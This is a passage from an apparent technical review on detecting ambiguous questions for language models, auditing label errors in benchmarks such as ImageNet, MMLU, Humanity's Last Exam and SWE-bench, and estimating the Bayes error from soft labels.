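| AmbigQA, all six scores | 0.555 | 0.571 | 0.575 |
| TriviaQA, semantic entropy | 0.641 | 0.759 | 0.673 |
| TriviaQA, all six scores | 0.787 | 0.795 | 0.788 |
| TriviaQA, iterative prompting | 0.204 | 0.568 | 0.196 |

Adding the estimated ambiguity improved every score in the table, by about 0.09 to 0.12 for semantic entropy. When the predictor already used all six uncertainty scores, the gain was only 0.01 or 0.02. A simpler method, which uses the estimate to adjust the predicted error directly, raised the combined result on TriviaQA to 0.813.

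The estimate often helped more than the true label. Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest that this is because a probability carries more information than a yes-or-no label. That can hardly explain the last row, where the true label brought no improvement and the estimate almost tripled the result. More likely, the estimate carries information about errors as well as ambiguity, because the researchers derived it from uncertainty scores and other properties of the model's answers. If so, the true-label column better shows how much knowing about ambiguity helps, and its gains are small. On TriviaQA, even that column is an uncertain guide, because another language model supplied the "true" labels.

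A third collection, NCQA, contains yes-or-no questions on which the evidence may conflict, such as "Were the Middle Ages the Dark Ages?". If the evidence does conflict, either answer is graded as correct, so knowing the true ambiguity label is enough to know that the answer to such a question will be marked correct. With this label, the result rose from 0.499 to 0.967, an extreme increase that mostly reflects the grading rule. NCQA is also small, with only 234 training questions and 100 test questions.

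The researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 14B, versions of both trained to give more varied answers, and a 7B model trained to recognise ambiguity. All of them benefited, including the last three. But the researchers chose their predictors' settings on the same AmbigQA and TriviaQA questions they used for the reported results, so the figures are probably somewhat too high.

Their accuracy figures also help show how much error ambiguity causes. Qwen3 14B, graded by another language model, was wrong on 45% of the unambiguous AmbigQA questions and 50% of the ambiguous ones. Most errors on the unambiguous questions must come from missing knowledge or faulty grading. But the grader accepted a correct answer to any listed reading, so the 50% excludes answers that were correct only for a reading the user didn't mean.

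### Detecting an ambiguous question

The estimates of ambiguity behind these gains were weak. With Llama 3.1 8B, no single uncertainty score had an AUROC above 0.57 for telling ambiguous questions from clear ones on any of the three collections. The model's internal activations gave an AUROC of 0.73 on AmbigQA. Trained classifiers scored between 0.69 and 0.73 on AmbigQA and between 0.61 and 0.65 on the other two collections. A classifier trained on 10,000 labelled questions may also have learned which phrasings the annotators tended to mark as ambiguous.

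Asking a model whether a question is ambiguous works only in part. Most models that Su and Cardie tested in *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) recognised 60% to 80% of ambiguous questions, but they also called many clear questions ambiguous. One model had the opposite bias, recognising about 90% of the clear questions and at most 27% of the ambiguous ones. Giving the models retrieved passages made them more likely to judge a question clear, without helping them notice other readings. When given an ambiguous question without being asked to judge it, the models usually answered it instead of asking what the user meant.

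Another approach is to rephrase the question several times and see whether the answers change. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Disambiguate*, point out that a language model doing the rephrasing may remove the ambiguity. For example, it may rewrite "When did the team win the championship?" to name a particular team. The answers then agree even though the original question was ambiguous.

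Chen and colleagues instead made small changes to the questions, using fixed rules that do not depend on the question's meaning. They replaced a word with a synonym, expanded "Who's" to "Who is", or put "Hey so" in front. They tested three text models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, and models that also take images, on two collections of text questions and two of questions about pictures. On AmbigQA questions with a Wikipedia passage attached, the AUROC was 0.49 to 0.56 for semantic entropy, 0.50 to 0.55 for asking directly, and 0.56 to 0.63 for the better of their two methods. Their methods averaged between 0.61 and 0.64 over all four collections. This is an improvement, but it still leaves many ambiguous questions undetected.

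Clarifications offer a way around the proof that the model's probabilities cannot separate the two uncertainties, because they add new predictions to compare. Lee, Yoon and Lee (2026), in *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values*, reuse the earlier split of entropy, with possible clarifications C of the question x in place of candidate models and Y as the answer:

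$$H(Y \mid x) = I(Y;C \mid x) + \mathbb{E}_{C}\big[H(Y \mid x, C)\big]$$

The term I(Y;C|x) is the uncertainty that clarification removes, and the other term is the uncertainty that remains. Suppose a model answers the *Jungle Book* question half the time with Sterling Holloway, who voiced the snake in the 1967 film, and half the time with Scarlett Johansson, who voiced it in the 2016 film. If the model always gives the right name once the question specifies the film, clarification removes the whole bit of uncertainty. If it still splits its answers evenly, the bit remains because the model doesn't know which actor voiced the snake in which film. The method has nothing to clarify in a question like the one about *Frozen*, because both answers are right under the same reading.

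Lee and colleagues also divide the removable part among the phrases of the question, so that a user can see which words to make more precise. On AmbigQA with GPT-4, their total had an AUROC of 0.66 for detecting ambiguous questions, compared with 0.57 for semantic entropy and 0.61 for an earlier method based on clarifications. The total's AUROC was between 0.64 and 0.65 when GPT-5.4 mini or either of two Gemini models produced the answers. On AmbiEnt, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, sometimes with ambiguous wording, it was 0.78 with GPT-5.4 mini, compared with 0.58 for semantic entropy.

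These methods may also depend on alternative answers that the model cannot produce. A model with no information about the 2016 film will always answer "Sterling Holloway", even though the question is ambiguous. Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Clarification?*, therefore distinguish the answers that a question allows from those that a particular model can supply. Larger models could supply more of the allowed answers, but even GPT-5.5, the strongest model they tested, fell well short of the full number on average.

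The method asks the model six times to list every plausible answer. For each answer, the model writes a more specific version of the question, then answers that version ten times. The method keeps the answer if it appears in at least six of the ten attempts. If it keeps two or more answers, it treats the question as ambiguous for that model. By this standard, most earlier detectors performed close to chance, and the new method did best overall. It cannot catch errors that the model repeats consistently, because false answers can pass the check too. For larger models, asking once for a list of possible answers worked surprisingly well.

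Mistakes in AmbigQA itself are part of the problem. Tang and colleagues found questions marked ambiguous that have only one answer as worded. One asks for the latest version of the iPhone's software, and the annotators had created extra readings by adding different years. Other entries lacked a valid reading or gave a wrong answer. Like the mislabelled test digits, these mistakes make detectors look worse than they are. In a set with equal numbers of clear and ambiguous questions, if a fifth of the ambiguity labels were wrong at random, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.77 would appear to score 0.66. Tang and colleagues built a corrected set of 100 questions, 96 of them from AmbigQA, and their method's advantage over the others was clearest on that set.

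## Relabelling studies of benchmark errors

Test sets other than AmbigQA also have faulty labels. To learn how many of a model's recorded errors are the model's fault, researchers have people label the test items again and compare the new labels with the old ones. They can then sort the errors into those on ambiguous items, those on mislabelled items, and clear familiar errors.

Some teams re-examine every item or a random sample. Others re-examine only the items that a model got wrong, which is much less work. If a model misses 400 of 10,000 images, reviewers need to look at only those 400. But this design is biased in the model's favour. Nobody checks the items where the model repeated a wrong label and was marked correct, so correcting the labels can raise the model's score but not lower it.

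Sorting the errors also takes judgement. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) gives examples of four kinds of faulty label in ImageNet. A digital watch is labelled "stopwatch". A photograph of a shovel and a tent has a label only for the shovel. "Screen" and "monitor" are separate classes but mean practically the same thing. An agaric, a kind of mushroom, is labelled "mushroom" although "agaric" is also a class. Only the stopwatch label is strictly wrong. In the other cases the label is acceptable, but the test counts an equally good answer as an error.

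Relabelling studies can show what errors on familiar data consist of, but they reveal very little about novel inputs, because test items normally come from the same source as the training data. If reviewers find few novel inputs among a model's errors, the test may simply have contained few.

### Why label faults make up more of a better model's errors

Suppose 3% of the labels in a test of 10,000 items are wrong, and that every answer to a mislabelled item counts as an error. A model that is wrong on 20% of the correctly labelled items makes 1,940 errors on those and 300 on the mislabelled ones, so 13% of its recorded errors fall on mislabelled items. A model that is wrong on only 1% of the correctly labelled items makes 97 errors on those and the same 300 on the others, so the share is 76%. With a share ρ of wrong labels and an error rate e on correctly labelled items,

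$$\text{share of recorded errors on mislabelled items} = \frac{\rho}{\rho + (1-\rho)\,e}$$

The number of wrong labels stays the same while the model's own errors become rarer. A perfect model would score 97% on this test, and a model could score higher only by giving wrong answers that match wrong labels.

Models trained on labels from the same annotators sometimes repeat the wrong labels. If a model repeats a third of them, only 200 of the 300 count against it, and the two shares fall to 9% and 67%. The share still rises steeply as the model improves.

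### Photographs

In *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson and colleagues (2019) collected about 50 human judgements for each of the 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10. The resulting dataset, CIFAR-10H, gives every image a soft label, and other researchers have since used these labels to estimate the Bayes error. A 2% share for an unlikely class is only one vote in 50 and may come from someone pressing the wrong key, so it does not show that the image is ambiguous.

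ImageNet's makers showed workers a photograph with one proposed label and asked them to confirm it. A worker asked whether a photograph shows a laptop will say yes and has no reason to mention the desk. In 2020 three teams instead asked people which labels fitted. In *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues took 10,000 of the 50,000 validation images, which researchers use as a test set, and had annotators choose a label for each object from a short list. They found more than one valid label on 21.6% of images. In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues had crowd workers review the labels six models suggested for the whole set, and the figure was 14.9%. In *Evaluating machine accuracy on ImageNet*, Shankar and colleagues had three experts review the predictions of 70 models for 20,000 images, and the figure was 18.3%.

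Beyer and colleagues corrected ImageNet's labels and found that the newest models had begun to match the corrected labels more often than the original labels did. They also found that gains on the original labels now predicted gains on the corrected ones less well than before.

A year later, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), searched ten widely used test sets with an algorithm called confident learning. For example, it flags an image labelled 1 if a model's probability for "7" is at least as high as its average for images labelled 7. People then checked the flagged items and found that, on average, at least 3.3% of a test set's labels were wrong. The true rate may be higher because they did not check the unflagged items. Correcting the labels did not change the ranking of the models.

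By 2022 the best classifiers were right on more than 96% of ImageNet images when any valid label counted. In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) examined all 676 errors that one of these classifiers, Google's ViT-3B, still made on the images Shankar and colleagues had relabelled. A panel of five researchers voted on each answer that earlier reviewers had not seen, discussed any disagreements, and then went through all the remaining errors again. They dismissed 298 of the 676 errors (44%) because the model's answer was acceptable, the case was unclear or the recorded label was faulty. This raised the model's accuracy from 96.3% to 97.9%.

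That left 378 real mistakes. The panel called 155 of them "major", meaning that someone who knew the classes would find the answer obviously wrong, as when the model took pieces of dough for a jigsaw puzzle. These made up less than a quarter of the 676 errors originally recorded. The other mistakes were subtler, such as confusing two breeds of large white dog. About 14% of the 378 mistakes involved the closest thing to novel inputs in the study, objects that resembled an ImageNet class without belonging to any, such as a chinchilla that the model called a hamster.

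Vasudevan and colleagues also noticed that 797 validation images were exact copies of training images, each with a different label in the two sets, because ImageNet's makers had removed duplicates within each class but not across classes. ViT-3B matched the recorded label on only 42.5% of these copies, compared with 89.5% of all validation images. Its accuracy on the copies with reviewed labels was 93.4% when any valid label counted. Most of these errors existed only because the test accepted a single label, and a novelty score could not have flagged any of them.

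The most thorough re-examination so far covers all 50,000 validation images. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) trained seven annotators, gave them related classes together and had them draw a box around each object. The annotators could see suggestions from models. The table compares the new labels with the originals and shows how often two models' answers were among the new labels. GPT-5.4 is a general-purpose model from OpenAI, while EVA-02 is a classifier trained on ImageNet's original labels.

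| Images | Number | GPT-5.4 correct | EVA-02 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One valid label, same as the original | 28,685 | 80.9% | 96.9% |
| Several valid labels, including the original | 15,279 | 80.6% | 96.7% |
| One valid label, original wrong | 2,763 | 46.1% | 35.6% |
| Several valid labels, original wrong | 1,387 | 40.2% | 29.8% |
| No object from any ImageNet class | 1,886 | not graded | not graded |

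The last three rows add up to 12% of the images, the share whose original label was wrong. A third of all images have several valid labels, far more than the earlier teams found. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), an earlier, partial relabelling of 625 classes by the same group, found about 40%. The figure depends on how thoroughly annotators search each image. The seven annotators at first marked every object they could find, including specks recognisable only from their surroundings, but later marked only objects people notice at once.

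Few of these images are truly ambiguous, because most show several recognisable objects. One exception is a photograph of white cream on someone's skin, which could be sunscreen or body paint. Volkov and colleagues do not count such cases separately, so their study does not estimate how common they are in ImageNet.

The new labels raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 72.5% to 77.6% but hardly changed EVA-02's (91.33% to 91.38%). EVA-02 had apparently learned the annotators' habits as well as the classes. The scores imply that it repeated the original label on at least 33% of the images in the third and fourth rows. It gained credit on other images for valid answers that differed from the original label, which roughly offset the credit it lost for matching wrong labels. Two thirds of its errors under the new labels fall in those two rows, which hold less than 9% of the graded images. Some of these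 images are also difficult to classify, since GPT-5.4 did badly on them too.

Label errors also affect tests of how models cope with unfamiliar images, such as a set of 50,889 sketches of ImageNet's classes. Volkov and colleagues selected the images on which two very different models gave the same answer. That shared answer was wrong for 4.7% of photographs with corrected labels, and it differed from the recorded label for 13.4% of sketches. From the difference, they estimate that at least 2,861 of the sketches are mislabelled. This assumes that the two models are no more likely to share a mistake on a sketch than on a photograph. That is doubtful if sketches are less familiar to both models, so the estimate may count some model mistakes caused by novelty as label errors.

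### Sentences that people read differently

People often disagree about a text item even when they have all read it carefully. *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?* (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020) introduced ChaosNLI, a dataset with 100 human judgements for each of 4,645 items. For most items, annotators decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For the rest, they picked the more plausible of two explanations.

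Models were almost always right on items where people largely agreed, but barely better than guessing where people disagreed. Most of the errors the best models shared were on items with low agreement. However, the researchers had chosen the 3,113 sentence pairs because only three of the original five annotators had agreed on their labels, so the results do not show how common disagreement is in the full collections.

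When 100 judgements split 60 to 40, the standard error is about five percentage points, so it is very unlikely that nearly everyone in the wider population would give the same answer. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski reached a similar conclusion in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (2019). Disagreement persisted as they collected more ratings and gave raters more context, and random slips would not produce such stable splits.

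Disagreement among people does not fully explain the models' poor results. Even if only 60 of 100 people choose the majority answer, a model that always gave that answer would score 100% against the majority label. The models failed to predict which reading most people preferred, and part of that failure is avoidable. Ambiguity limits the achievable score when the recorded label comes from one person or a handful, because their vote can easily differ from the majority of a larger group.

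### Benchmarks for language models

Researchers have now audited several of the best-known tests of language models:

- MMLU is a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, which Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, re-examined to produce a checked sample called MMLU-Redux.
- SVAMP and GSM8K, two sets of school mathematics problems, are among the 15 older benchmarks from which Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, made cleaned "platinum" versions.
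- Humanity's Last Exam, or HLE, consists of 2,500 expert-level questions. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI research tools, audited part of it, as Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, reports. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, checked all of it.
- SWE-bench Verified and its successor SWE-Bench Pro ask models to change real software, and automated tests decide whether the change works. OpenAI audited the two in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) and *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

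| Benchmark | Items checked | Who checked | Found faulty | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 5,700 | 14 experts | over 9% of the sample, about 6.5% of the full test | in virology, one model rose from 57% to 93% |
| SVAMP | 300 | the researchers, where any model erred | 10% | average errors per model fell from 18.8 to 4.3 |
| GSM8K | 300 | the researchers, where any model erred | 9% | average errors per model fell from 10.1 to 5.2 |
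| HLE, chemistry and biology | 321 | an AI agent and outside experts | about 29% | not measured |
| HLE, all subjects | 2,500 | outside and in-house experts, with AI help | 46% repaired, 28% left uncertain | up 8 to 12 points |
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 of 500 | at least six engineers per task | 59% of the 138 | OpenAI stopped reporting scores |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 731, of which 286 in depth | AI agents with a researcher, and five engineers per task | 27% or 34% of the 731 | OpenAI withdrew its recommendation |

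The faults in MMLU are very uneven across subjects. In virology, 57 of the 100 sampled questions were faulty, and 33 of those had the wrong answer recorded. Many were easy questions whose answers had probably been garbled when someone copied them from a textbook. When Gema and colleagues dropped the faulty questions, Llama 3.1 405B moved from 16th place in virology to joint first, but only 43 questions remained, and a single question separated first place from fifth.

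In law and formal logic, models matched the recorded answer on faulty questions about as often as on sound ones, or more often. A model that reasoned correctly should have disagreed with many of the recorded answers to the faulty questions. The researchers suspect that models had memorised the test during training. Expert relabelling can also introduce errors. Vendrow and colleagues compared 100 of their own mathematics labels with MMLU-Redux and found one question on which an expert had replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

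**The platinum benchmarks.** In 8 of the 14 text benchmarks, faulty items caused more than half of the models' recorded errors. The share was 77% for SVAMP and 48% for GSM8K, but zero for two sets of program-generated logic puzzles. GSM8K's 27 faulty questions added only about five errors per model on average, perhaps because a model can often guess what a muddled question was meant to ask.

The GSM8K results can also illustrate how the share of errors due to faulty questions grows as models make fewer real mistakes. On the cleaned questions, OpenAI's o1 made 2 errors at its highest setting and Mistral Small made 19. If each had also lost the average five points to faulty questions, these questions would account for about 70% of o1's recorded errors and 20% of Mistral Small's.

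After the cleaning, most models still failed on some simple questions with one evident answer. One question asks what "it" refers to when somebody stirs coffee with a pen and "it got full of ink". Several leading models of early 2025 did not choose the coffee. When a division came out as a whole number, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes added one to the result, and it did so 20% of the time when the right answer was prime. Before the cleaning, developers could easily have dismissed such failures as label noise.

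**Humanity's Last Exam.** *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) describes two stages of review for the exam's questions. But the experts spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy fully, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong or misleading*. In its audit, FutureHouse found that published research contradicted about 30% of the recorded answers and supported about 50%, while the other 20% depended on interpretation. The exam's makers then did their own check and found an error rate of 18%.

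The makers' selection method probably increased the share of faulty questions. They kept only questions that leading models failed, and a model nearly always fails a question whose recorded answer is wrong. Suppose 5% of the submitted questions had wrong recorded answers, and the models failed all of these but only 30% of the sound questions. Questions with wrong recorded answers would then make up 15% of those kept. The earlier formula applies here because a test built from recorded errors contains label faults in the same proportion as the errors do.

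Zhai and colleagues, most of them at the Chinese company Alibaba, found that only 668 of the 2,500 questions were sound as released. This overstates how much the errors affected scores, because some of the 1,143 repairs changed only the explanation that accompanies an answer. After the repairs, GPT-5.2's score rose by 10 points across all the text-only questions and by 38 points on those whose wording or answer had changed. If its results on the other questions stayed the same, about a quarter of the text-only questions must have had their wording or answer changed.

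After the repairs, all seven models in the published results did better on the changed questions than on the whole exam. GPT-5.2, for example, got 52% of the changed questions right and 43% overall. The changed questions may simply be easier, because the selection process let an easy question into the exam only if its recorded answer was wrong. But the team also used answers from leading models as evidence when deciding on repairs, which may have biased the new answers towards what models tend to say. The published scores are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

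HLE's makers have since released HLE-Diamond, which Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* describes as a refined and updated set of 1,000 questions. The questions differ, so comparing an HLE-Diamond score with an older HLE score does not show how much the faults affected scores.

OpenAI audited the 138 SWE-bench tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. In 35.5% of them, the tests required a detail that was not in the task description. One test, for instance, required a function named exactly "get_annotation", so a correct solution that used another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features missing from the description. These tasks resemble the underspecified questions in the previous section.

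About 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16%, are faulty. If no model could pass any of them, the highest possible score would be about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%. This limit is not strict, because GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Its written reasoning on one of them used knowledge of the software's release notes.

OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but then estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken too. The best models passed 80.3% of the tasks, so they must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some broken tasks have tests that accept incomplete work, which raises scores. A review limited to failed items would miss these faults.

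### Doubts about the reviewers' verdicts

A reviewer who sees the model's answer may be swayed by it. The panel that examined ViT-3B's errors could see its answer and its confidence. In one case, the model had classified a yellow car as a taxi. The panel identified the city from a bridge in the background, looked up that city's taxis and concluded that the model was right. Their conclusion seems sound, but they would have had no reason to do this research if the model hadn't given that answer.

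Vasudevan and colleagues' new labels raised ViT-3B's accuracy by 1.6 points but the best human's by only 0.1. An earlier panel had already reviewed the human's answers, whereas many of ViT-3B's had not been reviewed before. This is a simpler explanation for the difference than a bias towards models, though such a bias is possible.

The more recent audits suggest that bias does not explain most of the faults. Volkov and colleagues report that when GPT-4o disagreed with their annotators on difficult images, the annotators accepted its suggestion about half the time. They acknowledge that suggestions may still influence people. In the audit of SWE-Bench Pro, engineers had to form their own judgement before seeing the automated analysis, and they found 249 broken tasks, compared with 200 found by the AI agents and the researcher. However, they reviewed only tasks that an automated filter had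 already flagged, so they had reason to expect faults. A stricter test would mix in unflagged tasks, or show the recorded answer and the model's answer in random order without revealing which was which.

Accepting several labels can also hide real mistakes. If a photograph shows a desk, a keyboard, a mobile phone and a T-shirt, a classifier that names any of the four gets full credit, even if a user wanted to know about the phone. Volkov and colleagues tested this by cutting the photographs into pieces and grading the models on each piece. For roughly one image in ten, the models failed to recognise the largest object but correctly identified another.

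They also made 38,628 larger crops, each containing exactly one labelled object, so that only that object's label, or an equivalent one, was acceptable. EVA-02's accuracy was 77.8% on these crops and 91.4% on whole images. Excused mistakes cannot explain all of the difference, because cropping also removes surroundings that help identify an object, and the crops were somewhat novel to EVA-02, which learned from whole photographs.

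## Estimates of the lowest error any classifier could reach

Relabelling shows whether a model's answer was acceptable, but researchers need the Bayes error, the lowest error any classifier could reach, to tell whether another model could have done better on the same inputs. If a classifier is wrong on 5% of familiar inputs and the Bayes error is 3%, better training can lower its error by at most two percentage points.

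### Averaging soft labels

With two classes, let c be the probability that an input belongs to the first class. The best possible answer is wrong with probability c or 1 − c, whichever is smaller. Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022), in *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, estimate the Bayes error by averaging this over n inputs:

$$\hat E = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min(c_i,\, 1-c_i)$$

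Suppose five inputs have soft labels 0.9, 0.6, 1.0, 0.5 and 0.2, each giving the probability of one of two classes. The smaller of each label and one minus that label is 0.1, 0.4, 0, 0.5 and 0.2. The mean of these values is 0.24, which is the estimate of the lowest error any classifier could reach.

The calculation needs neither a classifier nor the inputs. A hospital could do it from its doctors' stated confidence without storing any patient's data. With 10,000 exact soft labels, the estimate would be within 0.7 percentage points of the truth at least 95% of the time. Researchers usually have to use the share of annotators who chose each class instead, which makes the estimate too low.

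Suppose three people label the nearly closed 4, for which c is 0.5. A quarter of the time all three agree, and the digit contributes 0 to the average. Otherwise they split two to one, and it contributes 1/3. Its expected contribution is 0.25, half the true value. With one annotator it would be 0, and with 50 it would be 0.44. The bias is much smaller for clear inputs. At c = 0.9, three annotators give 0.09 on average instead of 0.1.

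Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, prove that with m annotators per input, the estimate falls short by at most the average over inputs of

$$\min\left\{\frac{c(1-c)}{m\,|2c-1|},\ \sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2m}}\right\}$$

The bias therefore shrinks as 1/m where most inputs are clear, and more slowly, as 1/√m, where many are split almost evenly between the two classes. For CIFAR-10H, which has about 50 judgements per image, they calculate a shortfall of at most 0.28 percentage points when the ten classes are merged into animals and everything else. The earlier bound by Ishida and colleagues was 56 points. For the new figure, they assume that the Bayes error is no higher than 0.05%, the error of a leading image classifier on the original labels. The CIFAR-10H annotators disagreed more than that, so the shortfall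 for their labels could be larger.

### Correcting distorted soft labels

Annotators can also be overconfident or underconfident. Adding annotators does not help, because their average converges to the wrong value. Ushio and colleagues' correction requires only that the soft labels rank the inputs correctly, from least to most likely to belong to the first class, and that each input has one ordinary label drawn from the true probabilities.

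The method sorts the inputs by soft label. It then uses isotonic regression to replace the soft labels with the non-decreasing sequence closest to the ordinary labels in squared error. Suppose the ordinary labels of six sorted inputs are 0, 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1. The third and fourth are out of order, so both become 0.5, and the corrected soft labels are 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. The estimated Bayes error is 1/6. Six inputs are far too few in practice, because the guaranteed margin of error shrinks only with the cube root of the number of inputs.

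The assumption about order is necessary. Soft labels are *calibrated* if, for example, 70% of the inputs with a soft label of 0.7 belong to the first class. Suppose two classes are equally common and never overlap, and every input has a soft label of 0.5. These labels are calibrated because half of the inputs belong to the first class, but they give an estimated Bayes error of 0.5 when the true Bayes error is zero.

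In simulations, the corrected estimate stayed very close to the truth as long as fewer than about 2.5% of pairs were in the wrong order. Having few annotators is also a problem here, because chance then puts more pairs in the wrong order. Inputs with quite different probabilities get the same share of votes, and the correction assigns them all their average probability. This averaging hides how clear some of the inputs are, so the corrected estimate tends to be too high.

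Ishida and colleagues applied a related correction to reviewers' scores at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, using each paper's acceptance or rejection as the ordinary label. The estimated Bayes error was between 6.8% and 9.6% in each year from 2017 to 2023. These figures measure how well the average score predicts the decision, not how often the conference rejected good papers. Someone who had also read the papers might predict the decisions better.

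When one class is rare, the Bayes error can make informative inputs look useless. Suppose 10% of patients have a suspicious feature on their scan, a tenth of those patients have cancer, and nobody else does. The Bayes error is 1%, which a program can match by always answering "no cancer". *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2026) extends the soft-label method to the *balanced error rate*, the average of the error rates within the two classes. Always answering "no cancer" gives a balanced error of 50%, while flagging every suspicious scan gives 4.5%, the lowest possible value.

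### Estimates from inputs and ordinary labels

Most data sets have only one label per input. The older method for these turns the Cover and Hart bound around. If the nearest-neighbour rule has an error rate R_NN, then with two classes and unlimited data

$$\frac{1-\sqrt{1-2R_{NN}}}{2} \;\le\; R^* \;\le\; R_{NN}$$

A nearest-neighbour error of 18% thus puts the Bayes error between 10% and 18%. But in a real sample, the nearest neighbour may be far away and have a different label for that reason alone. This extra error raises both limits, and even the lower one can exceed the true Bayes error. *Automatic Feasibility Study via Data Quality Analysis for ML* (2020) describes a tool developers can use to check whether a target accuracy is realistic. It runs several estimators and takes the lowest result, which is sensible if most of them overestimate the Bayes error.

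Theisen, Wang and colleagues (2021) instead fit a model of how the images arise in *Evaluating State-of-the-Art Classification Models Against Bayes Optimality*. Their model is a *normalizing flow*, a network that converts each image into a list of numbers through exactly reversible steps. They train it so that the numbers for each class form a bell-shaped cloud, with the same spread for every class. Because the conversion is reversible, the Bayes error is the same for the numbers as for the images. For two equally common classes whose centres are d standard deviations apart, it is 1 − Φ(d/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The earlier bell curves with means −1 and +1 have d = 2, which gives 15.9% again. With more classes, a computer can calculate the error numerically.

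This gives the exact Bayes error of the fitted model, which may differ from the Bayes error of the real images. The table shows seven of the eleven data sets that Theisen and colleagues studied, with the lowest error any classifier had reached on each by 2021. EMNIST contains handwritten letters and digits, and SVHN contains photographs of house numbers.

| Data set | Estimated Bayes error | Best classifier's error |
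|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.01% | 0.16% |
| SVHN | 0.76% | 0.99% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.46% | 0.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 3.36% | 3.09% |
| CIFAR-100 | 4.59% | 3.92% |
| EMNIST, 47 balanced classes | 9.47% | 8.95% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 16.4% | 24.0% |

On six of the eleven data sets, the best classifier made fewer errors than the estimated minimum, and on CIFAR-10 it made about an eighth as many. Later classifiers can only lower the record error rate, so estimates that were too high in 2021 remain so. Theisen and colleagues stress that the estimated minimum and the best classifier's error rate are similar for most data sets. They note that the flow fitted the CIFAR and SVHN photographs poorly, probably because it had too few training images.

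The MNIST figure, which amounts to one unavoidable error in 10,000 digits, may be too low. Weiss and colleagues judged 18 test digits potentially ambiguous. If each was equally likely to be either of two numerals, even the best classifier would get nine of them wrong on average.

A fitted flow can also produce artificial images with a chosen Bayes error, because widening the clouds makes the classes overlap more. Theisen and colleagues trained a strong classifier on 60,000 such images of clothes. Its error was close to the Bayes error when that was low, but the gap widened as the Bayes error rose. So a good part of a model's error can be avoidable even on very ambiguous data.

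### When a model scores below the estimated minimum

Ishida and colleagues found the same puzzling result using soft labels. They merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into two in four different ways, and each time a Vision Transformer, a type of neural network, had a lower error than the Bayes error estimated from CIFAR-10H.

They first suspected overfitting to the test set, since about 3% of CIFAR-10's test images have exact or near copies in the training data. Replacing those images raised the network's error slightly, and using a newly collected test set raised it much more, but the error was still below the estimated lowest possible error.

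A better explanation was that the two sets of labels came from different procedures. CIFAR-10's makers found the pictures by searching the web for each class name, then shrank them to 32 by 32 pixels. The CIFAR-10H annotators saw only the shrunken versions, so they were less certain. When Ishida and colleagues drew new test labels from the annotators' votes, the network's error equalled or slightly exceeded the estimate. The network was about as good as possible at predicting an annotator's vote, but the Bayes error for the original labels must be lower. A network may also be able to get more information from a small, blurred image than a person can, in which case human disagreement overstates how ambiguous the image is.

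The estimated Bayes error can depend heavily on the choice of labels, as results on Fashion-MNIST show. Ishida and colleagues collected about 67 judgements for each test image and merged the ten classes into two, one of tops, coats and dresses and one of everything else. They estimated a Bayes error of 3.48%. An ordinary network had an error of 3.85% on labels drawn from the votes, so by this measure about 90% of its errors were unavoidable. But the best classifier in the table was wrong on only 3.09% of the original labels, with all ten classes kept separate. Merging classes cannot raise the Bayes error, so unless that classifier had overfitted to the test set, the Bayes error for the original labels must be below 3.48%, and the annotators were less certain than the images warranted.

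A model that has learned the original annotators' shared mistakes, as EVA-02 apparently has on ImageNet, can also have an error rate below the estimate. If a new panel disagrees about the images with those mistakes, its votes raise the estimated Bayes error, while the model's error measured against the original labels stays low.

On a small test set, measured error depends partly on chance. If the Bayes error is 1.9%, the best possible classifier would average 9.5 errors on a test of 500 inputs, but about one time in six it would make six or fewer.

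Ishida and colleagues did not estimate the Bayes error for ImageNet or CIFAR-100. Many of the photographs in these datasets have several valid labels, and the Bayes error is defined for tasks in which each input has one. Researchers would first have to define the lowest error for a task with several right answers.

### Testing the estimators

On real data nobody knows the true Bayes error, so it is hard to say which estimator is best. Renggli, Rimanic and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Bayes Error Estimators on Real-World Datasets with FeeBee*, get around this by adding label noise of a known amount. If they replace a share ρ of the labels in a two-class data set with coin tosses, the Bayes error becomes

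$$R^*_\rho = \frac{\rho}{2} + (1-\rho)\,R^*$$

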